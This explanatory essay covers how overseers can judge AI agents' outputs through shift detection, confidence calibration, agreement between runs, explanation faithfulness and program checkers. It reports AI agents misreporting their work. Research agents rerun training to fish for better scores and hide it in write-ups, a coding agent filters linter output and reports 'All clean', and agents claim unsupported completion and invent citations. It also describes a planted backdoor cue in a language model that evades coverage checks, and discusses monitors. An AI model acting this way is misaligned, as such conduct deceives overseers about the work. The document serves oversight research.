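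Density scores fail because an input can be rare without coming from somewhere new. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and new values follow one of the same width centred on 2. The values 2 and −2 are equally rare among familiar inputs. But among new inputs, 2 is about seven times as common as it is among familiar ones, while −2 is about 400 times rarer. Only someone who knows where the new inputs come from can work out these ratios.

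Model-based scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average across 14 image classifiers, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. They did worse with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, missing more than 90% of examples from two other collections of text even though BART was 96% accurate on familiar data. Results were better for larger models trained on more data, but even for the largest image model that Li and colleagues tested, no score based on the model's features could reduce the error to 5%.

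### What one flag is worth

Suppose the company has a much better detector than these. It flags 90% of shifted inputs and 5% of the rest, and 2% of all inputs are shifted. Out of 10,000 inputs, the numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not shifted | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

A flagged input is shifted with probability 180/670, or 27%, and an unflagged one with probability 20/9,330, or 0.2%. Most flags are false alarms because ordinary inputs are much more common than shifted ones. A flag is still a good reason to look more closely, since a flagged input is over thirteen times as likely to be shifted as an input picked at random.

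If the detector catches only 40% of shifted inputs, as the image results suggest, the chance that an input is shifted becomes 14% if it is flagged and 1.3% if it is not. An unflagged input is then only slightly less likely to be shifted than one that nobody has scored. Even if an input is shifted, the agent may still handle it correctly.

### Watching a stream

A detector this unreliable on single inputs can still be very good at detecting a change across many. Suppose the merger raises the share of shifted inputs from 2% to 30%. The better detector then flags 30.5% of inputs, up from 6.7%. A flag on any one input is about 4.6 times as likely after the merger as before it, which is weak evidence that conditions have changed. Thirty flags among 100 independent inputs are tens of billions of times as likely after the merger as before it, which is very strong evidence.

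The administrator can also use the stream to interpret a single flag. Once she knows that 30% of inputs are shifted, she can use that as her starting estimate for any one input. A flagged input then has an 89% probability of being shifted, and an unflagged one has a 4% probability.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of testing whether batches of 10 to 10,000 images differ from earlier data. Most of their methods reduce each image to a few numbers and then test whether those numbers are distributed alike in the old and new data. The methods worked best when the numbers were the outputs of a classifier already trained for the task. The researchers concede that such tests cannot settle whether any given image is shifted. They also trained a second classifier to tell new images from old ones. People could then label the images it most confidently called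 new and check how well the original model did on them. A company with little time for checking could use the same method to choose which of its agent's changes to inspect.

Anyone overseeing a live system will want to look at the results every day, and ordinary statistical tests don't allow for that. They have their stated false-alarm rate only if someone looks once, at a time fixed in advance. Each extra look gives chance another opportunity to produce an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a sequential test that people can watch continuously:

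1. Use the original test results to compute an upper bound $U$ on the system's error rate.
2. Each time the outcome of a new case becomes known, compute a lower bound $L_t$ on the average error rate since deployment, with a method whose bounds hold at all times at once.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as $L_t > U + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest increase the company will tolerate.

If the error rate hasn't risen by more than $\varepsilon$, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most $\delta$, which the company chooses.

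Such a test can be slow. For the payroll agent, $U$ is about 4%, and with a tolerance of two points the alarm sounds when $L_t$ passes 6%. If the agent's error rate is 12% from its first day, even an ordinary test that checks the data only once needs about 80 reviewed changes, which is twelve days' work at 200 changes a month. A test that allows continuous watching needs more. Detection is slower still if the trouble starts late. After 1,000 changes with 3% errors, the agent's average error rate would reach 6% only after 500 more changes with 12% errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore describe a variant that starts a fresh test at every new case. This variant will eventually raise a false alarm, but on average not before $1/\delta$ cases.

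The test also requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and the company may not learn that until payday. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the missing outcomes with estimates of which cases are likely to be errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few true outcomes with a second model's predictions. The true outcomes are a valuable safeguard because the shift that misleads the agent may also mislead a model that estimates its errors.

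### What no detector of inputs can see

When the other team rewrites the pay-run program, requests to move bank details look the same as before. A detector that receives only the requests gives them the same scores before and after the rewrite, however much data it has. The administrator can discover the change only from outcomes or another source, such as the program itself or a message from the other team.

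Unfamiliarity is also a poor guide to error. Hospitals want a diagnostic model to work on images from a new scanner as well as flag them, and these two aims can conflict. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about a large set of unusual images, its accuracy on distorted versions of familiar ones fell by more than ten percent. Conversely, the agent's trial included requests with an outdated table description, so a detector built from the trial data would treat them as familiar, even though the agent got 80% of them wrong.

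In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examine whether a better learning method could produce a detector that works everywhere. They call detection *learnable* in a set of possible situations if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector in every one of those situations as its training data grow. They prove that detection is not learnable in general. An intuitive reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. The training data are the same whether unfamiliar inputs often fall in the overlap or never do, so the algorithm produces the same detector in both situations, even though the best detector differs between them.

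Detection can be impossible to learn even without overlap. But Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which it is learnable, such as when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that people should design different detectors for different situations. For the payroll agent, that could mean listing the changes most likely to cause trouble and checking for each directly. For example, the overseer could compare the database software's version number with the one in the trial, which takes a second and doesn't require a statistical test.

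### Shifts in language models and agents

An agent depends on more things that can change than an image classifier does. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the prompts, the model, the retrieval system that supplies it with documents, its tools, user feedback, and its refusal policy. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent's own actions can change its environment. For example, the payroll agent could move a column and make its description of the table out of date.

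Text is also hard to monitor, because the company has to decide what to measure. Tracking one narrow property will miss changes the company didn't expect, but tracking many at once will make it slower to notice each change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that revises its guess about what has changed as new text arrives. Each guess is treated as a bet, and winnings count as evidence of a change.

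In a simplified example, a hospital uses an AI scribe to write clinical notes, and 10% of the notes from an initial period mention a drug allergy. The monitor bets half its stake that such mentions have become more common. If the next note mentions an allergy, the stake grows by half of (1 − 0.1), or 45%. Otherwise it shrinks by half of 0.1, or 5%. While the true share is still 10%, the expected gain is zero however the monitor bets. If the share rises to 50%, the stake grows by about 17% per note and reaches 1,000 times its original size after about 43 notes. The full method in effect places a new stake at each note and adds up the winnings. If an alarm sounds when the total reaches 1,000 times a single starting stake, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 notes.

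The guarantee is exact only if the monitor has the exact original share, but in experiments 30 initial examples were enough to keep false alarms under control. On three sets of real data, including one from a clinical AI scribe, monitors that updated their guesses detected shifts faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm rate. When the change was easy to describe, monitors that used a language model to propose what to bet on were the fastest. They also described what had changed, which an overseer can use to check whether the note in front of her is affected.

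Other monitors work within a single run of an agent. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) fits monitors only to successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure. The monitors flag a run in progress when it departs from the successful ones. But this method resembles scoring single inputs, so it will probably miss runs that go wrong while looking normal.

Overseers can't count on the agent to notice that conditions have changed. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) had language-model agents run a simulated company for 132 months. Business conditions turned bad around months 40 to 60, when most of the agents' failures occurred. A human player had saved more than $150 million in cash beforehand. Only one agent, Qwen3.5-9B, built a comparable reserve, about $100 million, and most of the others stayed near their starting $15 million.

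### Estimating the reliability of one prediction

Some methods skip the question of whether an input is unfamiliar and estimate directly how reliable the prediction for it is. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, estimate how much a prediction would change if the model had learned from slightly different data. The obvious way is to draw many random samples from the training data, retrain the model on each and compare the predictions. To avoid the retraining, they approximate the parameters each new model would have had:

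$$\theta^* \approx \hat\theta - H^{-1}L\,(w^* - w_0).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ are the actual parameters, and $w^* - w_0$ is how much more or less often each training example appears in the new sample. $L$ and $H$ contain the first and second derivatives of the training error, which determine how far the parameters would move. If the resulting predictions vary widely, the original prediction is unreliable.

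They show that a prediction gets a good score if the training data contain similar cases (density) and the model did well on those cases (local fit). The administrator can check both informally. The trial included eight near-identical changes, which shows some density, and the agent succeeded on all eight, which shows good local fit, though eight cases are too few to be strong evidence of either.

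On most of eight standard data sets, the method detected large errors better than three alternatives. On data from a power plant, though, every method performed about as well as guessing. The method also requires the model's parameters and training data, and a company that buys its agent from a developer usually has neither.

An *uncertainty wrapper* uses information about the circumstances of each case, without changing the model. It builds on *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (Kläs, 2018), which distinguishes between errors the model makes even in good conditions, errors due to poor input, and errors from using the model outside its intended scope. Developers choose factors that might affect errors, such as rain for a camera, and a decision tree uses those factors to divide past cases into groups with different error rates. The developers then use separate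 data to compute an upper bound on the error rate in each group. For each new case, the wrapper finds the matching group and reports its bound, along with an estimate of the chance that the case is out of scope.

For the payroll agent, the trial results would give three groups:

| Group | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine task | 9 of 900 | 1% | 1.7% |
| Structural change, current description | 5 of 80 | 6% | 13% |
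| Structural change, outdated description | 16 of 20 | 80% | 93% |

If the log shows that the agent read the current description, a wrapper would report a risk of at most 13% for the payroll change. The company should confirm these bounds on new tasks, since it noticed the effect of outdated descriptions in the same results it used to calculate them. A wrapper also has the reference class problem, because people still have to think of the right factors. But they do so in advance, and anyone can read the tree to see why a case was given its risk bound.

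In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues built wrappers for small neural networks that identify types of blood cell, using samples from 100 healthy donors. Some of the factors the wrappers used compared a cell with others in the same sample, for instance by checking whether cells with similar measurements had received the same label. For one cell type, this kind of information helped reduce the average squared error of the wrapper's estimates from 0.00311 to 0.00279. Because every sample came from the intended setting, the case study left out the scope model and so did not test the part of the wrapper that should recognise a distribution shift.

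### The competence envelope

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, try to map the conditions under which a system can be trusted, which they call its *competence envelope*. A system is inside the envelope if its predictions meet a reliability standard and the reasons behind them, measured by the weight each input feature carries, have not moved too far from a reference.

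They argue for the second requirement with a theorem. Two agents could give identical answers on every task in the company's trial even though one of them deletes data whenever a table name contains a word that appeared in no trial task. Both agents would have the same accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage on the trial tasks, so none of these measures can show which agent is safe. Someone who could examine how the agents work might find the difference. The theorem covers only what people can learn before deployment, so it does not rule out a detector that detects the unusual word when it arrives.

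In the main experiment, a simple model predicted which of 30,066 messages from Telegram channels reporting on war would be forwarded most. The target for conformal coverage was 0.90, but coverage fell from 0.93 in January to 0.82 in May as the news changed. The weights behind the predictions changed little over those months but became unstable when training data were scarce. A measure of this instability rose from 0.13 with 4,000 training messages to 0.33 with 300. On 36,642 Reddit posts about climate, coverage also fell, from 0.94 in 2019 to 0.85 in 2023.

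They also built a monitor that works without knowing the true outcomes. It combines how easily a classifier can tell new inputs from old ones, how far the model's weights have moved, and how uncertain its predictions are. The actual error rate rose from 0.13 to 0.35 on Telegram and from 0.15 to 0.35 on Reddit. The monitor's readings rose too, with a rank correlation of 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit. Each correlation is based on only a handful of months or years, so even 0.90 is modest evidence.

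A more useful result for single outputs comes from letting the system answer only the 70% of inputs that the monitor rated safest. The error rate fell from 29% to 23% on Telegram and from 32% to 27% on Reddit. The Telegram figures imply that about 43% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, compared with 23% of those given. An overseer would benefit from checking the withheld cases first, but she would have little reason to trust the rest without checking.

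The evidence that inspecting a model's reasons reveals hidden faults is mixed. When Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare cue in the Telegram training data, they could make the model misread 88% of chosen messages, up from 28%. Coverage stayed at 0.90 and measured accuracy improved. The instability measure rose from 0.10 to 0.18, still below the 0.20 limit they used to define the envelope. They repeated the attack on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and it succeeded almost every time. They acknowledge that neither coverage nor an inspection of that model's reasons on clean messages revealed the attack.

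### When the system itself changes

The requests and the database can stay exactly as they were in the trial while the agent changes. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that its work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
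| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | After a session had been idle for over an hour, a bug deleted the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final responses | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

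InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model weights did not change. In Sosa's terms, the agent kept its skill but was in worse shape. Each change affected different users at different times, so the reports were at first hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find its cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes faults in serving the models the year before, which also looked like normal variation at first.

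If the developer's tests can miss such changes, a customer's probably will too, but they can still catch the large ones. The company could give its agent the same five tasks every morning. An outdated table description makes the agent fail 80% of structural changes. If a problem that severe affected the daily tasks, the agent would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting all five right. Small declines are much harder to catch. The company would need about 250 tasks to have a good chance of noticing a rise in the error rate from 3% to 6%.

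The morning tasks also have to resemble real use. If each begins in a fresh session, as the tasks in the company's trial did, they won't trigger a bug that appears only after an idle hour. Very long sessions need testing too, since they can exceed the lengths a model was trained on. The administrator checking the payroll change can see in the log whether the software version has changed since the trial, whether any tool returned an error, and how long the session has been open. If the session sat idle over lunch, she can have the agent redo the work in a new one, which would have avoided Anthropic's bug.

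## What do the system's confidence, consistency and explanations show?

The administrator has the agent redo the payroll change in a new session, and it proposes the same change again. It reports 97% confidence, explains why the change is safe and lists the tests it ran. This is evidence about the change only if faulty changes tend to come with lower confidence, less agreement between runs or weaker explanations than sound ones.

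### Why calibration is not enough

If the agent had reported 97% confidence on every task in the company's trial, it would have been perfectly calibrated, since it got 970 of the 1,000 tasks right. But as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy gives right and wrong answers the same score. The administrator already knew the error rate was 3%, so the agent's stated confidence would have added no information.

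She needs confidence with *resolution*, which is how far confidence differs between cases that differ in reliability. Suppose another agent makes the same 30 errors, 9 on the 900 routine tasks and 21 on the 100 structural changes, but gives 99% confidence on the routine tasks and 79% on the structural changes. It is also perfectly calibrated, and its lower confidence marks the riskier tasks.

The usual measure of this separation is the *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Useless confidence scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1. The trial allows 970 × 30 = 29,100 pairs of one right and one wrong result. The second agent's confidence is higher for the right result in 18,711 pairs and tied in 9,678, so its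 AUROC is

$$\frac{18{,}711 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 9{,}678}{29{,}100} \approx 0.81.$$

A *risk-coverage curve* shows what a company gains by accepting only the most confident answers. Coverage is the share of answers it accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. If the company accepts only the results that the second agent reports with 99% confidence, coverage is 90% and risk falls from 3% to 1%. If an agent always reports 97% confidence, the company has no basis for choosing among its answers and should expect a 3% risk at any coverage.

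Yet the second agent's confidence would not help with the payroll change. The agent reports 79% confidence for every structural change, so its AUROC among structural changes is 0.5. Its confidence shows only which kind of task it is doing, which the administrator can already see. An overseer should therefore ask how well confidence separates correct outputs from incorrect ones among cases like the one she is judging.

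### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected answers and stated confidence from 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also varied by subject. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 overall and 0.89 on applied and professional questions, but 0.49 on natural science, where its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Most subject profiles of single models were too noisy to rely on, but this gap was too large to be due to chance.

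Some companies' models have become much better calibrated. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o was on average 86% confident and 25% accurate at matching pieces of writing to their authors, according to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, was 64% confident and 63% accurate. DeepSeek V4, another recent model, was still highly confident and often wrong. But even a well-calibrated model can have little resolution, meaning that its confidence differs little between right and wrong answers. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence on that task was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, but only 8.5 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong.

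Models still make many of their errors with high confidence. In a test of question-answering agents from six companies, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that when the relevant evidence was buried, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol assigned at least 90% confidence to 88% of its decisions, and that these decisions included 69% of its errors.

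Such figures sound worse than they are, because most of the decisions were also in the top band. The other 12% of GPT-6 Sol's decisions contained 31% of its errors, so a decision below 90% was roughly three times as likely to be wrong as one in the top band. Checking those decisions first would help an overseer, but she would still miss most of the errors if she checked nothing else.

A model can also rank its answers well while the probabilities it gives are far too high. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) compared GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a *decision model* built to choose among given options and return a probability for each. GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of 0.9 or more for 76% of its wrong answers, compared with 14% for Jev. But on the half of its answers that each model was most confident in, both were about 94% accurate, and GPT-6 Sol did better over the whole risk-coverage curve. A company can correct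 inflated probabilities by rescaling them to match past outcomes, but this can't repair a bad ranking because it leaves the order unchanged.

It is also somewhat unclear what stated confidence measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the user that answer or withhold it. Their confidence predicted this decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The payroll agent's "97%" may therefore mostly show that it is likely to submit the change.

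When a model is asked for its confidence also matters. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that models were usually better at judging their answers after solving a problem than before. Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.50 to 0.79. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency in coding agents. For 100 hard software tasks, one agent wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code) and another agent built on the same model estimated the patch's chance of success. Estimates made before the work began had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.64, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for estimates made after reading the finished patch, though these differences could be due to chance.

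They suggest that a plausible patch reassures the agent reviewing it. In one case the estimated chance of success rose from 45% to 82% after the agent saw the patch, but the patch failed. This may explain the contrast with mathematics, since a model can run into the difficulty while working through a problem but sees only the result when it reads a finished patch.

### Probabilities inside the model

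A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every token it could write next. Some systems let users see these probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that small open models report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, and that measures based on token probabilities are substantially better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

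But a token probability partly reflects wording. A model might divide its probability between "the pay-run program" and "the payroll script" even if both phrases referred to the same program. Decision models avoid this problem because they choose from a fixed list. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.90 for 13 decision models tested on 1,273 examination questions.

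Models that reported similar probabilities were right at different rates. When Jev gave answers a probability of at least 0.9, the average probability was 98.2%, and 98.3% of the answers were right. For another model, Solar Decide, the average was 97.9%, but only 89.2% of the answers were right. A doctor who saw "98%" would face an error about once in 58 answers with Jev and once in 9 with Solar Decide. Some models' probabilities also changed when the researchers repeated a question. If a hospital accepts every answer above 0.9 without review, the same answer might go to a reviewer on one run, at 0.89, and be accepted on the next, at 0.91.

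Developers can also train a separate component to estimate whether an answer is right. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes one that reached an AUROC of 0.88 on a set of answers, 81% of which were right. At its standard cut-off, 95% of the answers it accepted were right. The published figures imply that it accepted about 65% of all answers and left the rest for people to check, although more than half of those were right too.

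| Signal | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 33 models (Cacioli) | General multiple-choice questions | 0.50–0.81 |
| Option probabilities, 13 decision models (Freyer and colleagues) | Medical examination questions | 0.77–0.90 |
| Separately trained score (*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*) | Question answering | 0.88 |
| Coding agents' estimates, before work or on reading the patch (Kaddour and colleagues) | Software tasks | 0.51–0.64 |

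The tests differ in difficulty, so we can't use the figures to rank the methods. But the lowest range comes from the task most like the administrator's.

### Agreement between repeated runs

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Comparing them word for word doesn't work, since one fact has many phrasings. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues showed that *semantic entropy*, which compares the meanings of the answers, could detect some fabricated answers. The version in *HalluScan* (2026) has four steps:

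1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, with a second language model as the judge.
3. Find the share $p_k$ of the answers in each group $k$.
4. Compute the entropy $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$.

Suppose the administrator asks the agent ten times which program reads bank details from the old table. Seven answers name the pay-run program in various words, two name the tax report, and one says that no program does. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

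$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80.$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30. With a value of 0.80, she has reason to look at the code herself. If she had skipped the second step and all ten answers were worded differently, she would have got 2.30 and concluded that the agent was guessing.

If the agent reads the same outdated description of the tables on every run, all ten answers could be wrong in the same way, and the entropy would be zero. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that semantic entropy detects *confabulations*, a subset of false answers. A model makes these answers up, and they tend to change from one run to the next. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes that the measure depends only on the model's own answers. *Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes a replacement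 for cases where semantic entropy fails, and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) warns that small disturbances to a model can change the probabilities on which the measure is based.

Strong agreement among a system's repeated answers can be nearly useless as evidence that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 attempts at each question. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's attempts gave the same answer in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so strong agreement hardly lowered the risk of error. Agreement was more useful when the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step. Its majority answer was wrong in 28% of cases with strong agreement, compared with 42% of all cases.

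Ding shuffled the answer options and found that part of the agreement came from an option's position in the list. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better on these questions. But repeated runs of any model share its training and often its inputs, so they can share an error. When the administrator gets the same change in a second session, she can rule out some accidents of the first, such as a bug triggered by an hour of inactivity. If both sessions read the same outdated file, though, their agreement is no evidence against an error caused by that file.

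### Agreement between different models

Asking a model from another company removes some of these shared causes, but models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

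Better models do not necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

An invented example shows how much shared errors matter. Two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agreed on would be wrong about 0.4% of the time. Suppose instead that when the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong 60% of the time, and picks the same wrong option in 87% of those cases. An answer they agree on would then be wrong 5.7% of the time, which is still better than the 10% for one model alone but fourteen times the risk calculated by assuming independence.

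In the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the models made the same prediction about success for 87% of tasks before the work began, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When told to look for bugs in finished patches, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, but 38% of those shared predictions were right. An overseer who wants a second opinion from another model should therefore ask it what is wrong with the change, and take a specific objection more seriously than an endorsement.

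### Citations and explanations

A citation shows an overseer very little until she opens and reads the source. The source may not exist, like the references that chatbots invented in 2023, or it may not support the claim. An agent's assurance about its citations can't replace this check. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents built other agents, Qwen3.6 described its web-research agent as validated, with all citations resolving, although one round earlier it had received an automated judge's finding that none of the citations matched.

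An explanation can be an argument that the output is right or an account of how the agent produced it, and an overseer should judge the two differently. "The new version of the pay-run program reads from the new table" is an argument. The administrator can look at the program, and what she finds is evidence regardless of how the agent arrived at the claim. "I searched every program that uses the old table" is an account, and it is useful only if it is *faithful*, meaning it reflects what the agent did.

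One of the failed patches in the coding experiment shows why arguments need checking. The first reviewing agent was 85% confident in the patch because it followed the pattern of similar code. The second, which was told to find problems, was 25% confident because another function would still leave the new field out of the result. Both explanations read well, but the second named a particular function, so a programmer could confirm it by reading that function.

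*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' summaries with their logs in 5,851 real sessions. A summary mentioned about one action in eleven, and a reader who had only the summary could recover about a fifth of the log. Summaries were equally sparse whether or not someone later had to correct the work, so a sparse summary was not a warning sign. The further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its summary tended to resemble that plan. The summaries were therefore more likely to mislead an overseer when the work had not gone to plan, which is when she most needs an accurate account.

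Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can sometimes read it. This reasoning can be more informative than a summary written afterwards, because it may contain doubts or shortcuts that the summary leaves out. But users often don't get the original text. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI supplied only summaries of its models' reasoning, and several Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. Both the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) conclude that visible reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence as models grow more capable.

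### Agents' reports on their own work

The clearest evidence that agents overstate their results comes from research tasks where people could compare the agents' reports with the records. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 thousands of dollars' worth of computing time each to invent a training method. Sol's method achieved 15% of the gains of a recent method invented by humans, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement, but both models' write-ups implied success.

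The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described their mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say that much of this was not directly untrue, and that they can't tell how far it reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whatever the cause, an overseer cannot accept the result without going through the records.

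The transcripts were good evidence here because they revealed a fault. A transcript with nothing suspicious is weaker evidence that the work is sound, since a model can take a shortcut without writing it down.

The problem extends beyond two models. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents wrote 135 scientific papers, and 114 of the papers failed an integrity check, most often because the agents claimed work they had never done or reported numbers that contradicted the records. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines the same papers for numbers attributed to the wrong source, reports that an AI judge ran the check. The judge reviewed each submission four times, checking, for instance, whether the reported values appeared in the recorded outputs and whether the described method matched the code.

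An overstated report can be much harder to spot than an invented one. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a program that looks for mistakes in code. The agent filtered the output down to one line, which gave the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none), and reported "All clean." It had run the linter, but that line shows only that the run finished. The linter may have found problems that it didn't fix.

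Admissions of failure are much more trustworthy than claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, nine of the final reports on building or improving an agent made claims that the record did not support, and all nine described the work as complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. If the payroll agent reports that it couldn't test the change against the pay-run program, the administrator can accept that without checking. If it reports that the test passed, she should find the test in the log and make sure it ran on the final version of the change. In four of six unsupported reports on newly built agents, the final code, or the part of it that the report's claims covered, had never run.

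A separate AI reviewer can be far more informative than the report's author. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured the share of errors that models could find in policy research papers. On papers with one error each, it rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% in July 2026. But someone has to act on what the reviewer finds. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days to answer unpublished research questions. AI reviews raised many of the same objections that human experts later made, and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and their final papers still presented negative results as substantive findings even though the experiments were too small. An overseer who has such a review should read it herself instead of relying on the agent's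 account of how it dealt with the objections.

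## When can an output be checked whatever produced it?

An AI reviewer's objections, like an agent's own report, help an overseer only as far as she can confirm them. For some outputs, she can skip both and check the output itself. Suppose some pairs of jobs in the pay run clash because they write to the same table. The administrator asks the agent to divide the jobs between Monday and Tuesday night so that no clashing pair runs on the same night. If the agent returns a schedule, she can go down the list of clashes and check that each pair is split between the two nights. If every pair is, the schedule works, whatever the agent's error rate, confidence or session history.

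### Checking each answer instead of the program

Formal verification proves, before a program runs, that it will be right on every input. This is hard for large programs and infeasible for a general-purpose language model, since nobody can write down the correct answer to every possible request. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) develops an alternative called a *program checker*, a second program that checks the first one's answer to a particular input. A grant summary on Grantome describes the result as a probabilistic guarantee for that one input.

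A checker has to meet two conditions. If the program is correct on every input, the checker must accept its answer. If the answer to this input is wrong, the checker must report a fault with high probability, whatever the program. If the program is right on this input but wrong on some others, the checker may either accept the answer or report a fault.

A checker can also test a program's answer by asking it further questions. Suppose a program reports that two networks of dots and lines have different structures, so that no relabelling of the dots would turn one into the other. The checker secretly flips a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result has the same structure as the first network. If the two networks differ, a correct program's answer always identifies the one the checker chose. If they have the same structure, the shuffled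 copy doesn't show which one was chosen, so the program can only guess, and over many rounds it will almost certainly guess wrong at least once.

A *certifying algorithm* supplies evidence with each answer, which makes the answer easier to check. In *Progress on Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn and Schweitzer describe a user who enters an input $x$ and receives an output $y$ with a *witness* $w$, an easily verified proof that $y$ is correct for $x$. The user or a checking program examines the proof, so the user need not trust the program that produced $y$.

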